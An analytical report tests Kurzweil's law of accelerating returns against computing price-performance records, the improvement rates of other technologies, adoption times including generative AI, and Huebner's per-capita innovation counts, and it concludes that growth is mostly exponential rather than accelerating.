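Computing records provide a better test of Kurzweil's law than milestones do, because engineers have recorded how fast each machine calculated and what it cost. Researchers must still choose which machines to include and which calculations to count, but others can repeat those choices. They can also check Kurzweil's curve against data from after he published it, which he could not have used to fit it.

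### From Moore's law to Kurzweil's curve

Moore's law is much narrower than any of Kurzweil's claims. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, proposed that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles every year. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*). The law describes how densely engineers can pack transistors, not computing speed or price, and its constant doubling time makes it a plain exponential.

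Kurzweil then made a two-step argument for faster growth. First, he reasoned that electrons in a smaller circuit have less distance to travel, so the circuit also runs twice as fast. Twice as many transistors at twice the speed would give four times the computing power every two years, or a doubling every year. Second, he extended the record back to before the chip existed, measuring calculations per second per dollar. His chart shows five kinds of hardware in succession: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He held that whenever one kind could no longer improve much, the next took over and improved faster, so that the doubling time fell from three years to one. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

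### A test on six long series

Nagy and his colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, tested whether such records are exponential. They used data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006 on storing, sending and calculating with information. Each of these three tasks has one series for technical performance, such as bits stored per cubic centimetre, and one for performance per inflation-adjusted dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards to optical disks, and the calculating data from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

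The researchers kept only the records, meaning machines that outperformed everything before them. This makes gaps in the data less harmful, since an ordinary machine missing from the list changes nothing. Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes a constant doubling time. Nagy and colleagues replaced the line with a more flexible curve:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

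Here α and β set the starting level and pace, and λ sets the shape. The curve becomes exponential as λ approaches zero, grows more slowly than an exponential when λ is above zero, and is hyperbolic when λ is below zero. This is equivalent to the growth equation dy/dt = k·y^(1+B) with B = −λ (own arithmetic). The doubling time changes by 0.693·λ years per year. If λ were −0.1, the doubling time would shorten by about 25 days every year, and a doubling time of two years would reach zero after 29 years (own arithmetic).

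They also allowed the errors to be correlated, more strongly for records closer together in time, so that a run of unusually good machines would not count as independent evidence.

In all six series, λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount, so the researchers rejected the plain exponential. They could not use the dates at which the fitted curves become infinite because the margins of error were far too wide.

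They then compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a piecewise exponential, which joins two exponentials at whichever date fits the data best. On the Bayesian information criterion, the piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six, although both have five adjustable parameters. But the differences were too small to rank the models, and the researchers did not rule out that the double exponential would predict best.

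This result supports Kurzweil less than it first appears to. The tests reject a constant doubling time over more than a century, but they do not establish that the doubling time keeps shrinking. A series that grew slowly until some date and then at a faster constant rate would also produce a λ below zero. The six rejections are also not six independent findings, because the performance and cost series for each task draw on the same technologies.

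### One break or steady acceleration

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (2007) found a break of that kind. He collected data on 253 devices and rated each against a person with pencil and paper, who scores 1 for adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in 80. He rated the earliest machines by how fast they added, and later ones by formulas that include memory and by standard test programs. Chaining different measures together could let errors build up over a trillionfold improvement, so he checked the index by having an ordinary Dell computer carry out a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times faster than manual calculation, compared with 410 billion times on his index.

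Nordhaus estimated that the cost of computing fell by only 0.6% a year before 1945, which is less than the estimate's standard error. From 1945 to 1955, the cost fell so fast that performance per dollar doubled about every year and a half (calculated here from his yearly rates). The best-fitting date for the break in the trend is 1944, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well.

Kurzweil's chart shows much faster growth over the same years. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 multiplies performance per dollar by about 10,000, while Nordhaus's rates multiply it by about 12 (own arithmetic). Part of the difference may arise because Nordhaus included operating expenses, a large share of the total cost for many machines, while Kurzweil used the price of the hardware. Nordhaus also warned that estimates for early machines can differ by a factor of three, but that is far too little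 to reconcile the two figures.

Nordhaus's doubling times do not shrink steadily after the war either. They lengthen from 1.5 years to 3.2 in the decade after 1975, then drop to 0.9 in the decade after 1985 and rise again to 1.1. The speed-up from 1985 is statistically significant, so his data contain two accelerations. Both a double exponential and a constant doubling time of somewhat under two years pass through the middle of this sequence.

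The American venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson disagrees, arguing in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that neither the Depression nor the world wars made a meaningful difference to the long-term trend. He also warned, in a remark to Nagy and colleagues, that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". Nordhaus used a statistical test to choose the break at 1944, which answers part of that objection, but he fixed his later breaks at ten-year intervals. The dispute is mainly about the pre-war data, which are sparse and uncertain. Later data are much better and can be used to test Kurzweil's predictions.

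### Doubling times since 2005

On Kurzweil's fitted curve, performance per dollar should have doubled every 1.2 years in 2000, every year by 2015 and every 0.9 years by 2025 (own arithmetic). *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 by matching the test scores of central processors, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, with their prices. The scores come from the industry's standard test programs, whose four versions measure either whole-number or decimal arithmetic, and either the time for a single task or the number of tasks done in a given time.

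Averaged across the four measures, performance per dollar doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015 and every 21 years from 2015 to 2022 (own arithmetic). The last figure exaggerates the slowdown because one of the measures, decimal arithmetic on a single task, became more expensive after 2015. For the measure that held up best, whole-number arithmetic on many tasks at once, the doubling time rose from 1.2 years to 2.8 and then 5.9. The sample also leans towards high-end servers, and pandemic shortages affected prices in the last years, although the slowdown had begun earlier.

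Much of the slowdown came from the end of Dennard scaling, the relationship by which smaller transistors needed proportionally less power. Until about 2004, it let engineers raise a chip's clock speed, the rate at which it carries out steps, without overheating it. Clock speeds then stalled. Transistor counts kept rising, but chips no longer gained the extra speed that had turned Moore's two-year doubling into Kurzweil's one-year doubling. Nordhaus found that computing power outpaced Moore's law between 1982 and 2001. In Coyle and Hampton's data, which begin around 2000, computing power lags behind Moore's law in every period.

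Graphics processing units (GPUs) may now be a better place to look than central processors, because most AI runs on them. GPUs, first built to draw images, perform thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks. Coyle and Hampton found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022 (own arithmetic). *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives similar figures, with a doubling every 2.07 years for models common in machine-learning research and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs of the day. The institute noted that this was slightly slower than Moore's law.

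Chips built specifically for AI have done better lately. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports that the average dollar spent on them bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, which is a doubling every 1.7 years (margin of error 1.4 to 2.3 years). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the market leader, Nvidia. A longer comparison suggests that neither the earlier near-standstill nor the recent return to Kurzweil's one-year doubling represents the long-term trend. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which also works out at a doubling about every 1.7 years (own arithmetic).

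*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers NVIDIA's datacenter chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years for calculations with 16-bit numbers, the lower-precision kind common in AI, and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. But prices doubled every five years. After adjusting for that increase, speed per dollar doubled roughly every 2 years for 16-bit calculations and every 2.5 years for 32-bit ones (own arithmetic).

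| Period | Hardware | Years to double performance per dollar | Kurzweil's curve at mid-period | Series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | All computers | 1.5 | 2.2 | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | All computers | 1.6 | 2.0 | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | All computers | 1.9 | 1.7 | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | All computers | 3.2 | 1.5 | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | All computers | 0.9 | 1.4 | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | All computers | 1.1 | 1.2 | Nordhaus |
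| 2005–2015 | Central processors | 3.4 | 1.1 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | Central processors | 21 | 1.0 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 2.1 | 1.1 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 3.7 | 1.0 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 1.7 | 0.9 | Epoch AI |

None of the series since 2005 has reached the pace of the 1990s. Doubling times have lengthened greatly for central processors but have stayed close to two years for the best hardware available for AI, with some sign of improvement since 2023. Growth is still exponential, and fast by the standards of almost any other industry, but the shrinking doubling time that set Kurzweil's law apart from Moore's has not continued. The hyperbolas of Nagy and colleagues fail for the same reason.

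Kurzweil's curve gives 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000 and 5 × 10^16 in 2025, an increase of 24 doublings. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second, or 15 doublings from the same starting point (own arithmetic from Epoch AI's figures). The curve was therefore about 570 times too high. A forecast that assumed no further acceleration, starting from Kurzweil's value for 2000 and keeping that year's doubling time of 1.2 years, would have been closer but still about 50 times too high.

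The plain exponential fitted to the whole of Kurzweil's twentieth-century curve, by contrast, is about 430 times too low, an error nearly as large as the double exponential's. Most of this error arises because the plain exponential was already 40 times too low in 2000 and counts conventional calculations, while AI chips perform a cheaper kind. If every AI operation counted as a hundredth of a conventional one, following Kurzweil's estimate of the difference in cost, the plain exponential would miss by a factor of about four (own arithmetic). Comparing levels across a change of measure is therefore unreliable. The doubling times within each series are better evidence, and they all show slower growth than Kurzweil's curve.

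Most of these series use the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, but real programs often run slower because the chip has to wait for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips, the rate at which data reach the processor, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. The figures in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also exclude the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings. Prices are an imperfect measure of technology too, since Nvidia charges a high margin, while Epoch AI values Google's chips at roughly what Google pays to have them made.

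### Better chips and bigger budgets

The computing power that AI companies own has grown much faster than these figures suggest, mostly because they have bought more chips. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the AI chips in its sample rose 16-fold after inflation, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Together, these increases multiplied the computing power sold per quarter by about 40, a doubling roughly every six months (own arithmetic). On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth came from higher spending and one quarter from better performance per dollar.

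A chart of the largest AI clusters, which are thousands of chips working together, also mixes growth in spending with growth in computing per dollar. It can rise steeply even if a dollar buys only slightly more computing than before. Nordhaus's figures for the world's fastest supercomputer, whose performance grew by 87% a year between 1993 and 2006, have the same problem. Such charts show fairly well what the richest laboratories can do, but Kurzweil's curve tracks how much computing $1,000 buys. Growth that depends on rising budgets has to slow once those budgets can no longer grow faster than the economy.

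Kurzweil might reply that rising spending is part of his theory. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he restated his model with corrected algebra. In this model, the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar rises in proportion to the resources people devote to computing.

The boom in AI chips helps test this mechanism. Taken literally, the model implies that a 16-fold rise in spending should produce a 16-fold rise in the percentage growth rate, but performance per dollar has grown about as fast since 2023 as it did on average between the P100 and the GB300. This evidence isn't conclusive, because AI chips are only part of the world's spending on computing, which Kurzweil put at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, and new money takes years to affect chip designs. Still, the model's strict proportionality looks wrong,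 and without some strong effect of this kind Kurzweil has no explanation for why doubling times should shrink.

### What $1,000 buys and what a brain needs

Kurzweil's best-known hardware forecast is that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023. In 2001 he estimated that power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. By 2005 he had lowered the estimate to 10^16, which he considered enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, and he kept the date of 2023. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19.

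Epoch AI counts bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, to compare chips that work at different precisions. In early 2023, $1,000 bought about 5.6 × 10^14 bit-operations per second, or 3.5 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The lower brain estimate was about 290 times the 16-bit figure, and the original estimate was about 570 times it. By the end of 2025, the lower estimate was about 115 times what $1,000 bought (own arithmetic).

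More generous counting narrows the shortfall but does not close it. Recent chips can work with 4-bit numbers, which are accurate enough for some AI tasks, and on those the shortfall at the end of 2025 was still about 29-fold. At 16 bits, Google's TPU v6e, the best value in Epoch AI's data, falls short by a factor of about 44 (own arithmetic), based on the chip's cost to Google rather than a market price. Adjusting Kurzweil's $1,000 for inflation, to nearly $2,000 today, narrows the gap by a factor of less than two. In the other direction, chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, although simulating one connection takes both.

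If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations per second around 2034 with 4-bit numbers and around 2037 with 16-bit numbers (own arithmetic). The forecast would then be 11 to 14 years late. Reaching the speed needed for the detailed simulation would take another 17 years at the same pace.

Kurzweil argued in 2001 that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity hardly mattered, because even an error of several orders of magnitude would shift the date by only a few years. This depends on the acceleration that failed to appear. At the rate his curve gives for 2025, a tenfold error shifts the date by about three years, but with a doubling time of 1.7 years it shifts the date by nearly six (own arithmetic). His estimates also assume that firing across connections is the right thing to count. The hardware figures can therefore show that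 the forecast missed by his own measure, but not when a computer will match a brain. Kurzweil himself thought that the machine would need the right software as well as enough hardware.

### The next kind of hardware

Defenders of the law such as Jurvetson and Kurzweil hold that the long-term trend continues when one technology levels off because another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. On this view, they would expect central processors to stall, and GPUs are the successor.

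The record gives this defence some support. Performance per dollar doubled only every 3.2 years in the decade before 1985, so an observer that year could have concluded that computing was levelling off, just before its fastest decade. GPUs also restored much of the lost pace for one important kind of work. With central processors alone, computing per dollar would have grown very slowly since 2015.

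But GPUs are a less complete successor than transistors were. They use the same silicon transistors, rearranged for calculations that can run side by side, and offer little benefit to a program in which each step depends on the one before. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe such specialisation as a route to further gains, "at least temporarily". Part of the recent speed comes from shortening numbers from 16 bits to 4, which leaves only two more halvings before they reach a single bit. Nvidia has also begun joining several chips into one because single chips are approaching the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print. None of the replacements Kurzweil listed in 2001, such as carbon nanotubes, optical computing and DNA computing, has taken over from silicon.

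Scientific simulation is a harder test of the handover, because it often needs 64-bit numbers. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 2 to 3.8 years, depending on how much of the chip the designers gave to such work. Because prices also rose, speed per dollar took between 3.5 and 15 years to double (own arithmetic). The successor has therefore restored the pace only for some tasks, although a better 64-bit chip might have been possible if Nvidia's designers had not put AI first.

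The defence also needs a condition under which it would fail. Kurzweil's version, in which each successor technology speeds up growth, has already failed. The doubling time should have fallen below the 1.1 years seen between 1995 and 2006, and nothing in the later series comes close. In a weaker version, successors only keep growth exponential. The lull before 1985 lasted a decade, so a fair test of this version would have to run longer, perhaps fifteen years. The version would fail if performance per dollar on a fixed set of tasks, measured on the best hardware of any kind, took more than four years to double on average over that period. Defenders would have to choose the tasks at the start, because each switch, from general programs to graphics chips and then to calculations with ever shorter numbers, has made progress look faster than it was on the earlier tasks.

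## Other technologies and the speed at which inventions spread

Testing Kurzweil's broader claim, that all technology accelerates, requires evidence from outside computing. Researchers have collected data on dozens of technologies, from beer and plastics to medical scanners. Most improve roughly exponentially, at very different rates, and there is little sign that the rates are rising.

### From hybrid corn to optical fibre

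Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, explain how to measure such a rate. They choose a quantity that buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, collect values over many years and fit an exponential curve. The curve's growth constant k is the improvement rate, and performance doubles every 0.693/k years. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, fitted such curves to 28 technologies. In every case, the curve accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published the rates for a slightly longer list. The table shows nine of these rates, with doubling times calculated for this report.

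| Technology | Measure | Data end in | k | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | Data rate × distance per dollar | 2002 | 0.651 | 1.1 |
| Microprocessors | Transistors per chip | 2006 | 0.363 | 1.9 |
| LED lighting | Light per lamp | 2009 | 0.362 | 1.9 |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 2004 | 0.293 | 2.4 |
| Passenger aircraft | Passengers × speed | 1975 | 0.122 | 5.7 |
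| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 2009 | 0.095 | 7.3 |
| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 2002 | 0.057 | 12 |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 1993 | 0.031 | 22 |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 2015 | 0.012 | 58 |

A constant k means plain exponential growth, not acceleration. The good fits do not rule out a gradual rise in k, because R² is a poor way to tell rising curves apart and because, where a series was long enough, the researchers used only its data from after 1976.

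Few technologies have such records. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to fill the gap using about five million US patents, sorted into 1,757 technologies. They measured how central each technology's patents are in the citation network, meaning how often chains of citations between other patents run through them. Among the 30 technologies with measured rates, technologies with more central patents tended to improve faster, and the researchers used this relationship to estimate the other rates.

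Researchers estimated that 83% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year, and over 60% by less than 12.5%. Candles, clothes hangers and hammocks are among the slowest. Only 201 technologies improve faster than computer chips, which the researchers put at 36.5% a year. These include 106 of the 174 technologies in computing and communications, but only about 6% of those in other fields (own calculation).

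The ranking is more believable than some of the figures. The top estimate, 228.8% a year for network management software, is a value of k, so it means performance rises almost tenfold every year (own arithmetic). None of the 30 measured rates is close to that.

### Time or experience

Economists and engineers have two standard formulas for falling costs. The generalised form of Moore's law makes the cost c of one unit depend on time alone:

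c = c0·e^(−mt)

Wright's law makes it depend on x, the total number of units ever produced:

c = c1·x^(−w)

Here m and w set how fast costs fall, and c0 and c1 are starting values. If w is 0.32, every doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. Theodore Wright proposed the formula in 1936 for aeroplanes. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he considered only cheaper manufacturing of a fixed design. Later researchers extended the formula to whole industries.

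Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these laws and several others on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past year and used it to forecast later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and reports that the two formulas' forecasts usually err in the same direction.

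The formulas perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially too. If x = x0·e^(gt), then t = ln(x/x0)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

c = c0·(x/x0)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. The economist Devendra Sahal noticed this in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed that the measured values of w cluster closely around m/g.

If Wright's law is right, costs fall faster only when production grows faster, and they fall more slowly once a market is saturated. Progress would then depend on demand and investment, with no built-in tendency to speed up. The Second World War is a rare test of Wright's law, because governments raised military output for reasons unrelated to falling costs. A study cited by Singh and colleagues attributes the decline in the cost of military products about equally to accumulated production and to the passage of time. In a working-paper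 version of their study, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) favoured Moore's law for long periods in which designs change, and Wright's law for a single design in a single factory.

Neither formula sets information technology apart. Nagy and colleagues disagree with Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare and that computing has spoiled people. In their data, gas pipelines and beer follow the same kind of curve as computer memory, only more slowly.

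### Whether constant-rate forecasts fall short

If technologies in general were accelerating, forecasters who assumed a constant rate would keep underestimating progress. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made thousands of constant-rate forecasts for past years and compared them with what actually happened. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear power. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after adjusting for inflation.

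Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year's change is the average change plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, a typical error in the logarithm of cost is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one year (own arithmetic). The actual errors grew roughly as the formula predicts but were larger overall, because good years tend to follow good years.

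Farmer and Lafond's forecasts showed no significant tendency to be too high or too low up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, whereas general acceleration would have made it faster. But few of their series are long enough to test distant forecasts, and 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. The test could also miss a gradual acceleration. On Kurzweil's computing curve, the growth rate rises by only about 13% per decade (own arithmetic), and random shocks could easily hide a similar rise in other technologies.

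Solar modules are the best-known success in the data. A watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond put the decline since 1980 at about 10% a year, which implies roughly 17% a year before then (own arithmetic). The steady 10% decline has transformed the economics of solar power, although it is slower in percentage terms than the decline before 1980.

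### Sequencing sped up and airliners did not

DNA sequencing is one of Kurzweil's examples, and its cost fell faster than that of any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's data. Reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* gives about $3 million for January 2008, $750,000 for October of that year and $500 for 2022. According to NHGRI, the US genome research institute that collected the figures, the cost began to fall faster in January 2008, when its centres switched from Sanger sequencing, the older method, to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once.

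That is the handover between methods that Kurzweil describes, and it sped up the fall in costs for several years. Costs halved twice in nine months of 2008. They reached roughly $1,000 by about 2016, and the next halving took around six years (own arithmetic).

The official series, which Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2025) reproduces without adjusting for inflation, stops in 2022. The most striking figures since then have come from manufacturers. Hoodline's *San Diego Upstart Drops $100 Genome Bombshell on Illumina* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Element Biosciences announced a $689,000 machine that it says can sequence a genome for about $100, with deliveries due in the second half of the year. If laboratories achieve that price, costs will have halved about every 1.7 years since 2022 (own arithmetic), a recovery in pace but still slower than after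 2008.

Such claims need checking against what laboratories actually pay. Future Timeline (2026) lists earlier "$100 genome" machines. Ultima Genomics made another, and when it arrived at the Wellcome Sanger Institute for trials in 2023, the institute was still paying around $500 a genome.

The trend for passenger aircraft once looked equally convincing. In Triulzi and Magee's data, the number of passengers multiplied by speed doubled every 5.7 years between 1926 and 1975, with an R² of 0.98. Another 50 years of this trend would have produced a 450-fold increase (own arithmetic). The Airbus A380, the largest airliner ever built, can carry about 850 people, less than twice as many as the jumbo jets of the 1970s, and it flies no faster. Airliners today cruise at roughly the speed of the Boeing 707 of 1958. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but no supersonic airliner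 has replaced it.

Engineers could build a faster airliner, but high fuel costs and noise restrictions limit the market for one. Flying has become much safer and cheaper instead. Defenders of the law can fairly say that progress moved to what passengers value more, but if they may switch measures whenever one stalls, no evidence could count against the law. The aircraft case also shows that a curve can fit past data almost perfectly and still fail to predict later decades.

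Technologies outside computing have not generally stagnated either. Nintil's blog essay *No great technological stagnation* cites data on energy technologies that show some plateaus but no overall slowdown since the 1970s. Slow exponential growth describes most technologies better than acceleration or stagnation does.

### Restricting the law to information technology

Defenders often reply that the law covers only information technologies, so aircraft are irrelevant. Kurzweil's wording in 2001 allowed both this narrow reading and a broader one, so the reply isn't purely an excuse invented afterwards. But aircraft speeds had stalled decades before he wrote.

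The patent estimates support the view that information technologies improve faster than others, but that doesn't mean their rate of improvement is rising, so restricting the law to these technologies saves only a weaker claim. The growth of computing per dollar has in fact slowed since the 1990s. The category also needs a definition that doesn't depend on speed, or the claim becomes circular. If genome sequencing counts as an information technology because DNA carries information, printing on paper should count too. LED lighting has improved as fast as microprocessors without processing any information. The patent study avoids the circularity by using an existing classification, and 68 of its 174 computing and communications technologies improve more slowly than chips.

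The narrower law also gives less reason to expect rapid change in other technologies. Cheap computing can speed up the design of an aircraft or a power station, but people still have to build and test the result. Kurzweil would need evidence that improvements in information technology speed up progress elsewhere, and the forecasting results show no sign of this up to the early 2010s.

### Years until an invention is common

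A technology can improve slowly and still spread quickly, so adoption needs a separate test. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil counted how many years inventions took to reach a quarter of the US population. His figures are 35 years for the telephone, 31 for radio, 26 for television, 16 for the personal computer, 13 for the mobile phone and 7 for the web.

The steady decline depends on the starting dates. Kurzweil counts television from the demonstrations of 1926, but it took 13 years if counted from the first regular American broadcasts in 1939. He counts the web from 1991, although it runs on the internet, whose forerunner began operating in 1969. Counting from 1969 gives the web 29 years (own arithmetic), which makes it slower than television.

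The time an invention takes to spread from about a tenth of homes to half can be measured without choosing a starting date for the invention. The telephone took some four decades in the United States, from the early 1900s to just after the Second World War. Television rose from 9% of homes in 1950 to 56% in 1954. Home computers took from 1984 to 2000 to make a similar rise. Television spread the fastest of the three, although home computers came later. Price, usefulness and the need for new wires or stations seem to matter at least as much as the date of the invention.

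Longer international records support the claim better. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. This adoption lag covers only the time until a technology reaches a country, so it ends when a few tractors arrive, even if most farmers still plough with animals. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), by Comin and Martí Mestieri, also examines how intensively people used technologies after they arrived. Poor countries had caught up with rich ones in adoption lags but had fallen further behind in intensity of use.

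Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, spread faster at first than any other technology in this comparison. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Altman said in October 2025 that it had 800 million weekly users. In surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by August 2024. So it passed Kurzweil's threshold of a quarter in under two years, at least among working-age adults. But people could use ChatGPT on computers and phones they already owned, without new cables or devices, so it spread more like a popular website than like the telephone.

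Survey estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and about a tenth said yes in autumn 2025. In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to almost a fifth. Most of that increase came from the change in wording. Both versions count a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot the same as a firm that has reorganised its work around AI.

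Hours of use give a better idea of intensity. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that by August 2025 about 55% of working-age adults used generative AI, but that workers spent only 5.7% of all working hours using it, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. No comparable records of working hours exist for the early years of electricity or the telephone, so the claim that adoption keeps getting faster is much better supported for first use than for intensive use.

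## Counts of inventions, patents and papers

Improvement rates and adoption times describe technologies that already exist, so they can't show whether people are inventing new ones faster. Several researchers have counted inventions, patents and scientific papers to find out. The totals have grown enormously, but some of the best-known studies report a decline in the number per person or in the originality of the average patent or paper.

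### A peak in 1873

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a reference book, *The History of Science and Technology* by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He divided the number of events in each year by world population. If technology has no limit, he reasoned, each invention helps people to make others, and this rate should rise exponentially. If there is a limit, the rate should follow a bell curve that peaks halfway to it. The curve he fitted is

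r = 15.11·P^0.3078·exp(−0.00001732·[P^0.3078·(t − 1832)]²)

where r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. A larger population makes the bell higher and narrower, as it would if more people used up a fixed stock of possible inventions sooner.

The curve peaks in 1873 at about 16 events per year per billion people (my calculation). The underlying data are more uneven, with the highest ten-year average around 1845 and dips during both world wars.

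Huebner added up the events under his bell curve over all time and called the total the economic limit of technology. He estimated that humanity had reached 85% of it in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. But the area under a bell curve is always finite, so the existence of a limit follows from the choice of curve. Huebner showed that the bell curve fits better than an ever-rising exponential, but he did not try a curve that falls from its peak and then levels off above zero, which would fit a decline without implying any limit. He also allowed that the limit might lie in the human brain instead of in technology, in which case AI could reverse the decline.

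Kurzweil's law concerns the total rate of change, not the rate per person. Huebner wrote that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population grew by a larger factor. Multiplying his per-person curve by world population gives about 21 events a year in 1873, 41 around 1980 and 36 in 2000 (own arithmetic). The total therefore kept rising for about a century after the per-person peak, but it only doubled, whereas a rate that doubles every decade, as Kurzweil claims, would have grown more than a thousandfold.

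Dividing the number of innovations by world population also counts people who have little chance to invent. Modis (2005) argued in *Discussion of Huebner Article* that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of humanity. If a third of the world's people produce all the innovations, and their share of the population falls to a sixth because population grows faster elsewhere, the world rate per person halves even though nobody has become less inventive.

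Huebner thought that dividing by population, if anything, understated the decline. World population grew 3.8-fold between 1900 and 2000, while world output per person grew 9.6-fold, so dividing by output per person would make the decline steeper. But output per person doesn't measure how many people are trying to invent things. Dividing by the number of researchers would be more informative, though it would measure how much each researcher achieves rather than how fast technology changes.

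### What the event list leaves out

In *Entering a dark age of innovation*, a *New Scientist* article about the study (Adler, 2005), Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary and had "no basis as a measure of innovation". The objection is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to the milestone charts in Kurzweil's own book, which rest on far fewer events.

A bigger problem is that the editors of a reference book decide how much space each period gets. To keep a history of five centuries readable, they can't give the twentieth century fifty times as many entries as the nineteenth, even if that many events merit inclusion. The entries also differ greatly in importance. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 events for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner argued that removing such minor improvements would make the decline steeper. That may be true, but their inclusion also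 shows that one event in 1990 is not comparable to one in 1870.

The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 in 2012 between Huebner's index and figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. This agreement makes it less likely that Bunch and Hellemans's choices were eccentric, but it can't rule out a bias that historians share, because Murray also relied on historians' judgements of what mattered.

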